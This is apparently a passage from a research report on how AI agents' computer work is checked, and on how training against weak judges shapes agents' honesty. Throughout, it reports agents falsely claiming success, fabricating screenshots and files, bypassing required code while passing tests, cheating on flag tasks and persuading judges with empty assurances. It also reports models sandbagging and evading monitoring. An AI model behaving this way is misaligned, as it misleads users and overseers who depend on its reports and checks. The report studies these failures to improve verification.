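The best input for a judge depended on the type of file. For slides, judges did about as well with the tree alone as with the tree and screenshots together. Screenshots alone worked best for documents, and the combination worked best for spreadsheets. Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra material can distract a judge. But with only 24 document runs, one changed verdict can move the score by several points, so the ranking may not be reliable.

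### Scripts that read files and settings

An evaluator with access to the application's state may not need a judge. OSWorld's scripts look up a setting or compare a saved file with a correct copy. The scripts in *OpenComputer* work similarly.

Two audits of OSWorld disagree about the errors such scripts make, though the scripts look like the strongest check available. Cui and colleagues reviewed every run the scripts had passed and found no wrong passes. Two annotators then reviewed the runs the scripts had failed and agreed that 34 were successes, a wrong-fail rate of about 14%.

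These errors arose mostly because the scripts recognized only some of the possible correct results. One task was to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent named it "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a short list of names, including "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". Another task was to add a column to a table that had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C. In a third task, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean through a command instead of the menus, and the script marked the task as failed.

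Li and colleagues found that OSWorld's official scoring scripts sometimes reject correct work and sometimes pass failed work. They ran the benchmark with two agents based on GPT-5.5, one that used only the screen and one that used only commands and code. They scored both with an LLM judge that could inspect the live machine and see the specification behind each task's official check, and people reviewed the judge's reasoning. The judge recovered real successes that the scripts had missed, especially in LibreOffice and in tasks that involved several applications. In the image editor GIMP, it also rejected results that the scripts had passed even though the image was fabricated or identical, pixel for pixel, to the original. These cases do not show how often the scripts pass failed work.

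The audits may disagree because they covered different agents. An agent that works through GIMP's menus will mostly produce images that GIMP could produce, while an agent that works in code can write any image file, including ones that the checking script's author never thought of. If so, the wrong-pass rate depends on both the script and the agent, and a check that is safe for one agent may be weak for another.

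A grader can read the final files accurately and still miss how the agent made them. In one *WeaveBench* task, GPT-5.5 had to build a monitoring dashboard with three panels and supply a screenshot of each. It took a real screenshot of the first panel. For the other two, it cut a piece out of that screenshot and wrote "Memory" and "p99 Latency" over it. Someone who opened the three files one at a time might well have accepted them, but the record of the run showed the image editing.

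Li and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring the same runs twice. A judge that saw only the final deliverables passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of tasks, while one that could also read the record of the run, and gave zero for fabricated evidence, passed it on 33.3%. Some of the difference comes from correct results that the stricter judge penalised because the agent reached them by a forbidden route.

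### A judge with more than pictures

The CUA-Universe judge uses a language model to assess up to 15 screenshots, the list of actions, the output of any commands and evidence about exported files. For tasks that produce a file, its instructions give command output priority over the screenshot, because many applications don't refresh their display after something else changes the file.

Shi and colleagues compared this judge's verdicts with human scores. For each of the 16 applications, they took 30 runs that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected. Three annotators scored the runs without knowing the verdicts.

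| Applications | Wrongly accepted, of 30 | Wrongly rejected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Writer, Thunderbird, VLC, Audacity | 0 | 0 |
| LibreOffice Calc, Zotero | 0 | 1 |
| LibreOffice Impress, VS Code, Blender, QGIS | 0 | 2 |
| Chrome, Draw.io | 0 | 3 |
| Kdenlive | 1 | 1 |
| GIMP, OBS | 1 | 3 |
| Godot | 2 | 2 |

Of the 480 runs the judge accepted, the annotators rated 475 as complete successes and five as partial ones. Of the 480 it rejected, they rated 25 as complete successes. Adjusted for how often the judge accepts work in each application, the wrong-pass rate is about 1% and the wrong-fail rate is between 4% and 5%. The judge and the annotators agreed on 97% of runs.

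The differences between applications are weak evidence, since no errors in 30 runs is consistent with a true error rate of around 10%. The overall result is more reliable, but the annotators re-scored recorded runs. If they relied on the same screenshots and command output as the judge, anything missing from the recording could have misled both in the same way. The agents had also worked partly through commands, which leave a clearer record than clicks.

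### Sending a second agent to look for evidence

When nobody has written a script to check an agent's work, a second agent can open the application and look. In one of Cui and colleagues' cases, a user on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, asked an agent to switch on Do Not Disturb mode to silence notifications.

The agent clicked at the top of the screen, and a panel opened with the Do Not Disturb switch off. It then tried to click the switch, but the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The panel had closed, perhaps because it timed out or because the click missed, and the screenshot didn't show whether the switch had moved. The agent told the user that it had turned on Do Not Disturb.

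The checking agent first looked at two saved screenshots. The one with the panel open showed the Do Not Disturb switch off, and the one taken after the click showed only the desktop. Neither showed whether the click had turned the setting on, so the agent took a new screenshot of the live machine. It showed a notification about software updates, which suggested that Do Not Disturb might still be off, because it should have suppressed the notification.

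The checker then tried to open the panel itself. It clicked in the top right corner and opened the power menu by mistake. It pressed Escape to close the menu, then clicked the clock in the middle of the bar. The panel opened, and the switch was still grey. The checker ran several commands to confirm the setting and returned a high-confidence verdict of failure.

The agent wrongly reported success, and a judge with only the recorded screenshots would have had no firm basis for rejecting the report. But the task was easy to verify, since one click in the interface or a short command would have shown the answer.

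Cui and colleagues' checker, VAGEN, starts with the evidence that takes the least effort to get and stops as soon as it has enough. At first it sees only the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough, it chooses earlier screenshots to look at. It runs commands, runs code or operates the interface only if it still needs more evidence. Operating the interface can change the state the checker is supposed to inspect, so Cui and colleagues recommend running the checker in an isolated environment and, where possible, restricting it to read-only actions.

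VeriCUA, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, splits verification between two models. The judge writes three to five specific checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The probe operates the live interface to look for evidence on the unresolved checks, then reports back with screenshots. The judge can use the probe at most twice, for up to 15 steps each time. The verdict is success if every check is satisfied and failure if any is violated.

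The choice of check strongly affects whether the probe reaches a conclusion. In one task, a user wanted speaking notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, as the judge, had the probe compare all the slides with the planned notes, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. The trained VeriCUA judge had the probe look for a slide with no notes, and it found one, which was enough to show that the task had failed. In another task, the probe had to verify that LibreOffice's Presenter Console was disabled. It needed two steps when the check named the menu containing that setting, but gave up after nine when the check didn't name it.

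Wang and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with OSWorld's scripts supplying the right answers. A correct verdict scored 1 point without the probe and 0.7 with it. A wrong verdict scored −0.7 without the probe and −0.3 with it, and failing to reach a verdict scored −1.

These numbers determine when looking further is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a verdict based on the recorded screenshots is right, and r the chance that it is right after probing. If the judge always reaches a verdict, its average reward is:

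- without probing: q − 0.7(1 − q) = 1.7q − 0.7
- with probing: 0.7r − 0.3(1 − r) = r − 0.3

If probing leads to the right verdict 90% of the time, a judge that probes earns 0.6 points on average. Judging from the screenshots alone earns less than that when the chance of being right is below about 76%. The training therefore rewards the judge for looking further when it is unsure and for stopping when the screenshots are convincing.

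On desktop tasks, the trained judge agreed with the benchmark's own scripts 82.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% when Wang and colleagues did not let it use the probe. Agreement was 77.5% on mobile tasks and 62.75% on web tasks, neither of which it had been trained on.

### How much of the weakness lies in the interface

The results with better access suggest that much of the screenshot judges' weakness comes from the tooling around the interface rather than from the interface itself.

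Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's tools one group at a time and measured its agreement with OSWorld's scripts. With recorded screenshots alone, it agreed on 78.5% of runs. Adding commands and code raised agreement to 79.4%, adding the ability to click raised it to 82.0%, and the full set of tools raised it to 83.1%. Most of the evidence missing from the screenshots was therefore available through the interface to a checker that could click through it. On AndroidWorld, where VAGEN had no commands, it agreed with the scripts on 93.1% of runs, compared with 77.6% for a judge that saw only the final screenshot.

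*AJ-Bench* allows a rough comparison with well-instrumented domains, because it also includes file system and database tasks. When judges had tools, GPT-5 mini scored between 72 and 82 on office tasks and 67 or 68 on file and database tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 79 and 83 on office tasks and about 73 on file and database tasks. These results are evidence against the idea that a graphical interface makes work hard to judge whatever tools the judge has. They don't show that office work is easier to judge, because the tasks differ in many ways.

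The web result from VeriCUA gives little evidence about what a checker with access to the page structure or the server's database could achieve. Agreement was lowest on web pages, which seems to point the other way because programs can read them easily. But the web probe used only screenshots and page addresses, the judge had never trained on websites, and the tasks came from a subset chosen for being hard.

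Agreement with scripts can also understate a judge's accuracy. VAGEN's verdicts on the Claude agent's desktop runs matched the scripts 83.1% of the time and the human labels 92.9%, so almost ten points of the apparent error came from the scripts.

But access doesn't help much if the checker is a weak model. When Wang and colleagues ran VAGEN with a small 4-billion-parameter model in place of Claude, it agreed with the scripts on only 65% of their desktop runs. Training can make up for some of this weakness. Their own trained judge, a model of about 1 billion parameters, agreed with the scripts on 77% of the same runs.

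Engineers used to have to build programmatic access to each application, but CUA-Universe had a coding agent do most of the work. The agent found an application's existing command-line tools, wrapped its scripting interface or wrote new commands, producing about 404 commands for 16 applications. The method requires open-source or scriptable software, and CUA-Universe tried it only on desktop Linux. A closed commercial program may allow none of these approaches, in which case a checker can inspect only the screen.

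The main hypothesis therefore needs a more careful test than comparing desktop work with coding. Two companies could train agents on the same drawing program with very different checks, one using a screenshot judge and the other a script that reads the saved file. Trainers also have a reason to choose a weaker check, because a stronger one can take a lot of compute. VAGEN took about 17 steps to check a desktop task that the agent had attempted in about 28, and a trainer has to repeat that check for every attempt.

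## What training on a check teaches an agent about its report

A check used in training must score every attempt. The agent learns from these scores, and what it learns about reporting depends on whether its final report can change them.

### Rewards that ignore the report and rewards that depend on it

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the autosave task with a script that reads the settings file. The agent earns 1 point if the file contains the right number and 0 otherwise. If it never saved the change, it earns 0 whether it writes "Autosave now runs every five minutes" or "I couldn't change the setting." A state check therefore favours neither the false report nor the honest one, so the agent's reporting habits have to come from the rest of its training.

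Suppose an LLM judge scores the task from a screenshot and the final report. The screenshot shows a 5 in the box, which fits both success and failure, so the report can decide the verdict. If "I pressed Apply and confirmed the change" earns the point more often than an admission of failure does, training will make the agent write that sentence more often, whether or not it is true. The same happens when a person grades from the report.

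A judge can grade a task without reading the agent's report. Cui and colleagues, for example, removed the agent's own interpretations from the record before their checker judged a desktop task. But this works only when the task leaves some evidence besides the agent's account. When the task is to write a research summary or a strategy memo, a judge may have little to evaluate except the text itself. Trainers without state checks therefore tend to fall back on judges that the agent's writing can sway.

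### When a false claim earns more than the truth

Suppose an agent has failed a task, and a judge will score it partly on its report. Accepted work earns 1 point and rejected work earns 0. If the agent claims success, the judge accepts the claim with probability a, the wrong-pass rate, so the claim earns a points on average. If the agent admits failure, it earns h points, the reward the trainer has set for an honest admission. The false claim earns more on average than the admission whenever a is greater than h.

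The table compares a strict judge (a = 0.02) with a lenient one (a = 0.30):

| Wrong-pass rate (a) | Reward for admitting failure (h) | What earns more after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | False claim, by 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0 | False claim, by 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | Admission, by 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | False claim, by 0.20 |

If the trainer rewards only success, a false claim of success gets more reward than an admission of failure even under the strict judge, though its advantage is fifteen times smaller than under the lenient one. Adding a small reward for honesty makes admission the better option under the strict judge but not under the lenient one. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, the judge that read the agent's own text accepted 24% of failed runs, so the reward for honesty, h, would have to be above 0.24 for admission to get more reward than a false claim.

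Agents are often unsure whether they have failed. Let c be the chance that the work is correct, and suppose the judge rejects 5% of correct work. Claiming success then earns 0.95c + a(1 − c) on average. With the strict judge and h = 0.1, claiming success earns more than admitting failure once c exceeds about 9%. A reward that favors admitting failure when the agent is sure it failed can therefore still favor stating success as fact when the agent has good reason to doubt it. OpenAI's research on hallucinations describes a similar problem, in which some datasets reward a confident guess more than admitting uncertainty.

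A trainer could also impose a penalty, m, whenever the judge rejects a claim of success. A false claim then earns a − m(1 − a). With a = 0.30 and h = 0, the penalty has to exceed about 0.43 to remove the incentive for false claims. But the agent incurs the penalty only when the judge catches the failure, so the agent can also gain by making failures harder to spot. If that raised a to 0.60, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5.

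*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this selection for concealment. If a trainer withholds reward only from the cheating that a monitor detects, undetected cheating still earns reward. Removing the reward from every exploit works better in the model, because concealment then has no advantage and training favours honest effort on every task that has a solution. Finding all the exploits is difficult, however. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, but that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

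*Fixed or just hidden?* also considers rewarding agents for reporting that a task can't be solved. The result depends on the size of the reward and the share of reports that somebody checks, and sometimes on whether the reward starts before or after the penalty.

A large reward for admitting failure can teach an agent to give up. Suppose the agent loses 0.07 points for each attempt, perhaps because the trainer penalises long runs, and admits every failure. If p is its chance of solving the task and h is the reward for admitting failure, trying earns 0.95p + h(1 − p) − 0.07, while giving up at once earns h. With h = 0.1, trying earns more when p is above about 8%. With h = 0.35, which is enough to make admitting failure worthwhile under the lenient judge, trying earns more only when p is above about 12%. The agent would then learn to abandon a task it could solve one time in ten, and it would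 have no successes from which to improve. The trainer could reward admissions of failure only on impossible tasks, but someone would have to check that the tasks are impossible.

### How a judge's errors weaken or redirect learning

Errors in the check also affect how well the agent learns the task itself. Correct work earns an average reward of 1 − b, because the judge rejects a share b of it, and incorrect work earns a, the share of it that the judge accepts. Training uses the difference, 1 − a − b, to determine which attempts to encourage.

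With a = 0.02 and b = 0.05, the difference is 0.93, close to the 1 point of a perfect check. If a rises to 0.30 and b stays the same, it falls to 0.65. Cui and colleagues' figures for a judge that sees only the final screenshot (a = 0.23, b = 0.27) give 0.50. If a and b add up to 1, the judge accepts correct and incorrect work equally often, and the agent learns nothing about the task. If they add up to more than 1, training rewards incorrect work more often than correct work.

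A smaller difference is harder to detect amid the random variation in scores. The number of attempts needed grows roughly with the square of the factor by which the difference shrinks, so a signal of 0.50 needs about four times as many attempts as a perfect one. Some training methods rescale the scores to compensate, but this magnifies the random variation too.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a practical example of a signal that was too weak. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a simulator, a language model that predicts what a computer would display or return after an agent's action. In one version, an LLM judge decided whether each prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training barely progressed, mainly because the judge's wrong-fail rate, b, was too high. It rejected too many good predictions, even some that were close or identical to the real output.

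The calculation so far assumes that the judge accepts the same share of every kind of incorrect work. Such errors slow learning but don't reverse its direction as long as a + b stays below 1. Errors that favour one kind of failure can do more harm. Suppose saving the result is the hard part of a desktop task, and a screenshot judge accepts 90% of attempts in which the agent made the change on the screen but never saved it, but only 5% of other failures. If one in ten failures early in training is an unsaved change, a is only 0.135.

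An agent that tries to save properly, succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise fails visibly earns 0.32 points on average. If it makes the change on the screen without saving, it earns 0.90. Training therefore encourages it to skip saving. As unsaved work replaces the other failures, a rises from 0.135 towards 0.90, even though the judge has not changed. With b = 0.05, the signal 1 − a − b falls from about 0.82 towards 0.05.

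Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training agents that do AI safety research on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might write a test for whether a model is scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model.

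### The case for apparent-success seeking

In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt argues that something like this has already happened to current agents. Greenblatt calls the result apparent-success seeking, meaning an agent tries to look as though it has performed well, possibly at the expense of other goals.

One reply to the Redwood Research essay gives the underlying argument. Training can favor one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On hard-to-check tasks, graders can't distinguish looking successful from being successful, so both earn the same reward. Looking successful takes less effort, so training produces agents that aim for it. On easily checked tasks, an agent usually has to succeed to look successful, so the same agents do well there.

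The essay draws on Greenblatt's own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult projects without supervision. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote new asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

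Greenblatt often saw agents claim to have finished, then immediately admit to missing parts when asked whether they had followed all the instructions. This is evidence against the explanation that agents don't know they have failed. But it isn't decisive, because the question may have prompted the agents to check something they hadn't considered. Greenblatt also found that agents sometimes took a request to look for problems as a hint that there were some.

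The parts that agents skipped were typically more difficult, more likely to go wrong and harder for a program to check. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training rewarded agents for leaving out parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning the omission. This fits the arithmetic, but Greenblatt inferred it from how the agents behaved, without examining their training.

Reviews by other agents showed a similar weakness. Greenblatt found that write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a project had succeeded when it hadn't, and that runs in which the agent cheated could look better while accomplishing less. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately if the software running it had already used periodic reviews to decide what to work on. Using the reviews this way had, in effect, adapted the project to them without further training the model.

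Greenblatt suggests that the agents' behaviour came from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, combined with motivated reasoning, rather than from deliberate sabotage or a coherent hidden goal. For tasks that stretch future models as much as Greenblatt's tasks stretched these agents, Greenblatt sees about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year (by April 2027) and about a 45% chance that it will be almost completely gone. Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

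Slightly newer models still had related problems. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed completion in 29% of samples. But these tasks are much easier to check than the ones in the essay, so the results are only weak evidence for or against Greenblatt's forecasts.

### Replies to Greenblatt

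An employee of an AI company, whom another commenter calls Sam, wrote the most detailed reply to the Redwood Research essay. Sam accepted that the behaviour was more common than they had realised, but called it less frightening than the alternatives. Sam said it seemed to come from learned habits rather than strategy, and that agents generally admitted mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, and had expected models that cheat so much to be less willing to admit it.

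Another commenter gave a counterexample involving Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. The model had never started one subtask, but when the user asked why the work was taking so long, it invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. The example may come from an unreleased version, because Anthropic's report drew on several stages of the model's development.

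Another commenter argued that the essay understated the problem by attributing it to subconscious drives. The commenter thought everything in the essay could be explained by agents trying as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded. This explanation is easier to test because it predicts that an agent's behaviour will change if its beliefs about the grader change.

One commenter pointed out that much work is hard to check only at first. A strategy memo may be impossible to evaluate on the day an agent writes it, but six months later its predictions have come true or failed. A company could ask users what happened and train on the answers. Such a reward would lower a for some kinds of work, but each score would take a long time to arrive. It might also create new ways to cheat. Greenblatt warns that models could learn to tamper with the evidence behind these later scores.

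Another commenter said that a supplier of training environments had told them, at least a month before the essay appeared, that Anthropic had introduced new rules to prevent some of these behaviours. These rules may have changed the incentives themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 came out a few days after the essay, and the commenter found it better at finishing whole tasks, as one would expect if grading had caused the problem. But the account is second-hand, and the new model probably differed from the old one in many other ways.

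### Models that learned to persuade a judge

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a simulator that learned during training to raise its score from an LLM judge without making its predictions more accurate. The judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator did this by adding assurances to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.

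The team responded with three changes. It combined the judge's scores with a reward from programs that checked some predictions exactly, in a ratio of nine to one. It told the judge to require an exact match wherever the real output could not vary, so praise in those places earned nothing. It also showed the judge only the prediction and not the simulator's reasoning, which might contain praise. Most of the reward still came from the judge, so these changes presumably reduced the incentive to add assurances without removing it.

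The simulator was predicting a computer's output, not reporting on its own work, so this isn't a case of an agent lying to a user. But it shows that training against a judge can produce unfounded claims of success that nobody asked for. The team also used its simulators to train agents. If the claims had remained, an agent might have read "operation completed successfully" as a message from the computer, even after an action that would have failed on a real one.

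A commenter on the Redwood Research essay described a simpler training game called Word Chain. A language model has to link words so that each pair appears in a common phrase, and a reward model scores its answer. The language model learned to trick the scorer by stressing how common its phrases were, even when they weren't. It usually didn't mention this trick in its written reasoning, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would probably have missed it.

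### Honesty that depends on the grader

These cases show models learning to exploit a particular judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests more generally whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and calls this dependence reward-seeking. A model can reward hack without it, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

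In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Models may distrust what a prompt tells them about a grader, so Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs through further training. They trained two copies of the model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents stated that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote programs.

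The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use list comprehensions. If the copy whose grader likes them uses them 80% of the time and the other copy 30%, the gap is 50 points. A large positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the developer's. It matters that the grader and developer disagree, because a model that had only read that graders like comprehensions might assume that users like them too.

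Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an older OpenAI model, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. It stayed small when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against the developer, so training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete the task without the tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The two copies behaved similarly early in training but very differently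 late in training, when their honesty depended much more on what they believed the grader rewarded.

To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that other researchers had trained to reward hack. One, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points on the coding-style test, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less for a weaker reward hacker based on another open model.

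This is stronger evidence than Greenblatt's experience, because the tests stayed the same while the amount of training and the model's beliefs changed. It also supports the reply that agents are trying to do what training would have rewarded. But it comes from one training run, without the safety training a released model would receive, and it doesn't compare domains. A reward-seeking agent's beliefs about the check could matter as much as the check itself, because the agent would have reason to misreport where it expected the grader to reward apparent completion and to be honest where it expected the grader to check for honesty.

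### Paying for honesty separately

With a single reward, an agent that has failed earns a if it makes a false claim and h if it admits the failure. The confessions that OpenAI tested remove this choice because they earn a separate reward for honesty, which doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. If the confession judge accepts 80% of honest confessions and 50% of false ones, honest confessions earn more on average, whatever the value of a. An honest account of a success can earn as much as an honest account of a failure, so the model gains nothing by giving up on the task.

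OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way. After the model answered, OpenAI prompted it to list what the answer should have achieved, judge whether it had done so, and note any uncertainties. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those without misbehaviour. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, about a fifth of the misbehaviour would have gone unconfessed.

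Barak and colleagues later tested a newer version of the training by comparing the model's confessions before and after it. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective as a result, whereas before training it more often said it was unsure. The exception was a test of whether the model would deliberately do badly to avoid a limit on its deployment. In that test, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason for doing so.

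The confession judge scores the evidence and reasoning in a confession and doesn't need the right answer to the task, so developers could use the method on work that no program can check. OpenAI hopes that a true account is usually easier to support than an invented one. The word-counting experiment is consistent with this, since even a judge that counted badly could verify a failure once the model had pointed it out.

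A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that confessions make the judge's job easier only when the model admits to something. If the model reports that everything is fine, the judge has to check the original work, which is as hard as before. On a hard-to-check task, the judge might accept 95% of honest admissions but also 95% of false assurances, and then an honest admission would earn no more reward than a false assurance. Confessions therefore reduce, but don't remove, the reward's dependence on how easily the judge can check the work. They also don't correct the main report, so a user who sees only that report may still read a false claim.

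### Whether the habit spreads between domains

Developers usually train one model on many kinds of task. A habit learned from a lenient judge could therefore appear in work that a strict script checks, and cheating learned in coding could affect the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a post on the blog thezvi, cites a November 2025 Anthropic experiment. The researchers gave a model hints about how to reward hack, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. When the model learned to hack, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. When the researchers presented hacking as acceptable during training, the model still learned to hack but did not develop the other bad behaviour. So whether hacking led to other bad behaviour seems to have depended partly on how the training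 described hacking.

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found a narrower effect. The company trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 of its training environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But the study found no evidence of research sabotage, self-preservation or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. The model would do harmful things to succeed at a task, but otherwise remained aligned. Both studies found that cheating can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it, but they differ on how far it spreads.

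Cheating can also carry over from one problem to the next without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem then worked on a new problem with no record of earlier attempts. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had also come without such a record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference was much smaller, at 39% against 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, but it would not remove a habit learned in training.

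None of these experiments tested whether agents that learn to oversell hard-to-check work also oversell work that is easy to check. Greenblatt described the tendency to seek apparent success as fairly general across domains, but also wrote in the replies to the Redwood Research essay that learned behaviour was narrower and more tied to its context than expected.

If overselling spreads easily between domains, an agent that learned it from judges of essays might also oversell its code. Its misreporting rates in the two domains could then be similar, and comparing them would not reveal that weak checks had caused the misreporting in both. Comparing two copies of a model, one trained with a lenient judge and the other with a strict one, would avoid this problem.

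## How agents game checks in well-instrumented domains

When a strict script checks an agent's work, the agent has no reason to misdescribe that work, but it also has an exact target, which can be easier to reach than what the user wanted. The rival hypothesis therefore predicts more gaming in well-instrumented domains.

### Ways to pass a check without doing the work

A check tests for a result that good work produces, such as a file, a number or a passing test. An agent can game the check by producing that result in another way. It might read a solution that was left accessible, or look one up on the web. It might write code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected outputs, but fails on all other inputs. It might tamper with the scoring program, or exploit a bug in the software that runs the task.

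Some agents fabricate the end state that the task should have produced. In one case reported in *Tmax* (2026), a paper on a method for training agents for command-line work, an agent had to sort documents and extract the amounts from invoices, but it accidentally deleted the originals. It then made placeholder files with the same names and typed in the invoice table by hand, reasoning that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". The run scored 0, so the attempt to pass the check failed.

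Agents can pass many checks without solving the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) includes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three models were instructed to pass each check without solving the task, and they couldn't read the checking code. They succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). This is weak evidence of how often agents cheat unprompted, because the models were told to cheat. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight flaws that recur in benchmarks and presents BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to look for such flaws before a benchmark's users encounter them.

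A check that always recognizes the right answer can still pass a lot of work that involved cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode. In tasks of this kind, the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag, and the check only compares the submitted string with the correct one. In the study, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, for example by finding a published solution online. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately.

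The models failed to solve 73.9% of tasks legitimately, and 15.4% of all tasks passed without a legitimate solution, so the wrong-pass rate a is about 0.21. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, the judge that saw only a final screenshot had a similar rate of 0.23. That judge misread the state of the computer, whereas the flag check identified the flag correctly but did not test how the agent had obtained it.

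### A perfect score and a missing library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma and colleagues asked two coding agents to rebuild a Microsoft data table, written with the web framework React, in another framework called Angular. One agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The task description, which was the same in every run, specified a library of reusable parts that other developers could build into their own pages, and explicitly ruled out a demo. The original program served as the specification, so an agent could look up any behaviour it was unsure about.

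The oracle was a set of 222 tests that operated the table in a browser, and the original table passed all of them. A library does nothing until a page uses it, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to call the library.

Each agent did the job nine times, three times under each of three conditions. In the first, it had no access to the tests and had to verify its own work. In the second, it could run the tests any number of times, but saw only their names and whether they passed. Its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the instructions left out this caution and some advice on how to work.

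Ma and colleagues then inspected row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation in each library. They counted a feature as bypassed if the demo page had its own version and the library's version was unused or missing.

| Condition | Agent | Tests passed in each run, of 222 | Parts bypassed in each run, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
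| Tests, with caution | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests, with caution | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests, without caution | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests, without caution | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The score can't distinguish good libraries from bad ones. Claude scored 222 both with a library that the demo page used throughout and with one that the page barely used.

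To confirm the inspection's findings, Ma and colleagues used a no-op ablation, replacing a working library function with one that does nothing and rerunning the relevant tests. This resembles mutation testing, except that the planted fault tests whether the program uses the code. When they disabled column resizing in one of Claude's libraries, the number of passing resizing tests fell from 29 to 17. The same change to one of GPT's libraries left all 29 passing, because the demo page was running its own copy of the resizing code. Test results were unchanged for all twelve of the parts that existed but went unused.

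The agents' notes suggest that the tests changed what the agents thought their job was. In one run with the tests, GPT planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without the tests. When it had the tests, it wrote none and no longer included the file that lets other developers install the library.

The final reports were misleading to different degrees. One GPT run reported that it had delivered services for selection, sorting and sizing, and that 222 tests had passed. Both statements were true, but a reader would wrongly assume that the tests had exercised those services. Another run declared the component library complete when it contained only the parts that draw the table. The most misleading report came from the run with no library, whose entire output was one 1,758-line file. A user who checked only the test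 result would have found nothing wrong with any of these reports.

GPT's run with a score of 161 is the exception. The agent had access to the tests but only opened their help page. It built a library, reviewed it and stopped after about nine minutes, with a score in the same range as the runs without tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests, rather than merely having them, triggers the problem. That may be right, but the evidence is a single run in which the agent itself chose not to use the tests. Whatever made it skip them might also have made it build the library properly.

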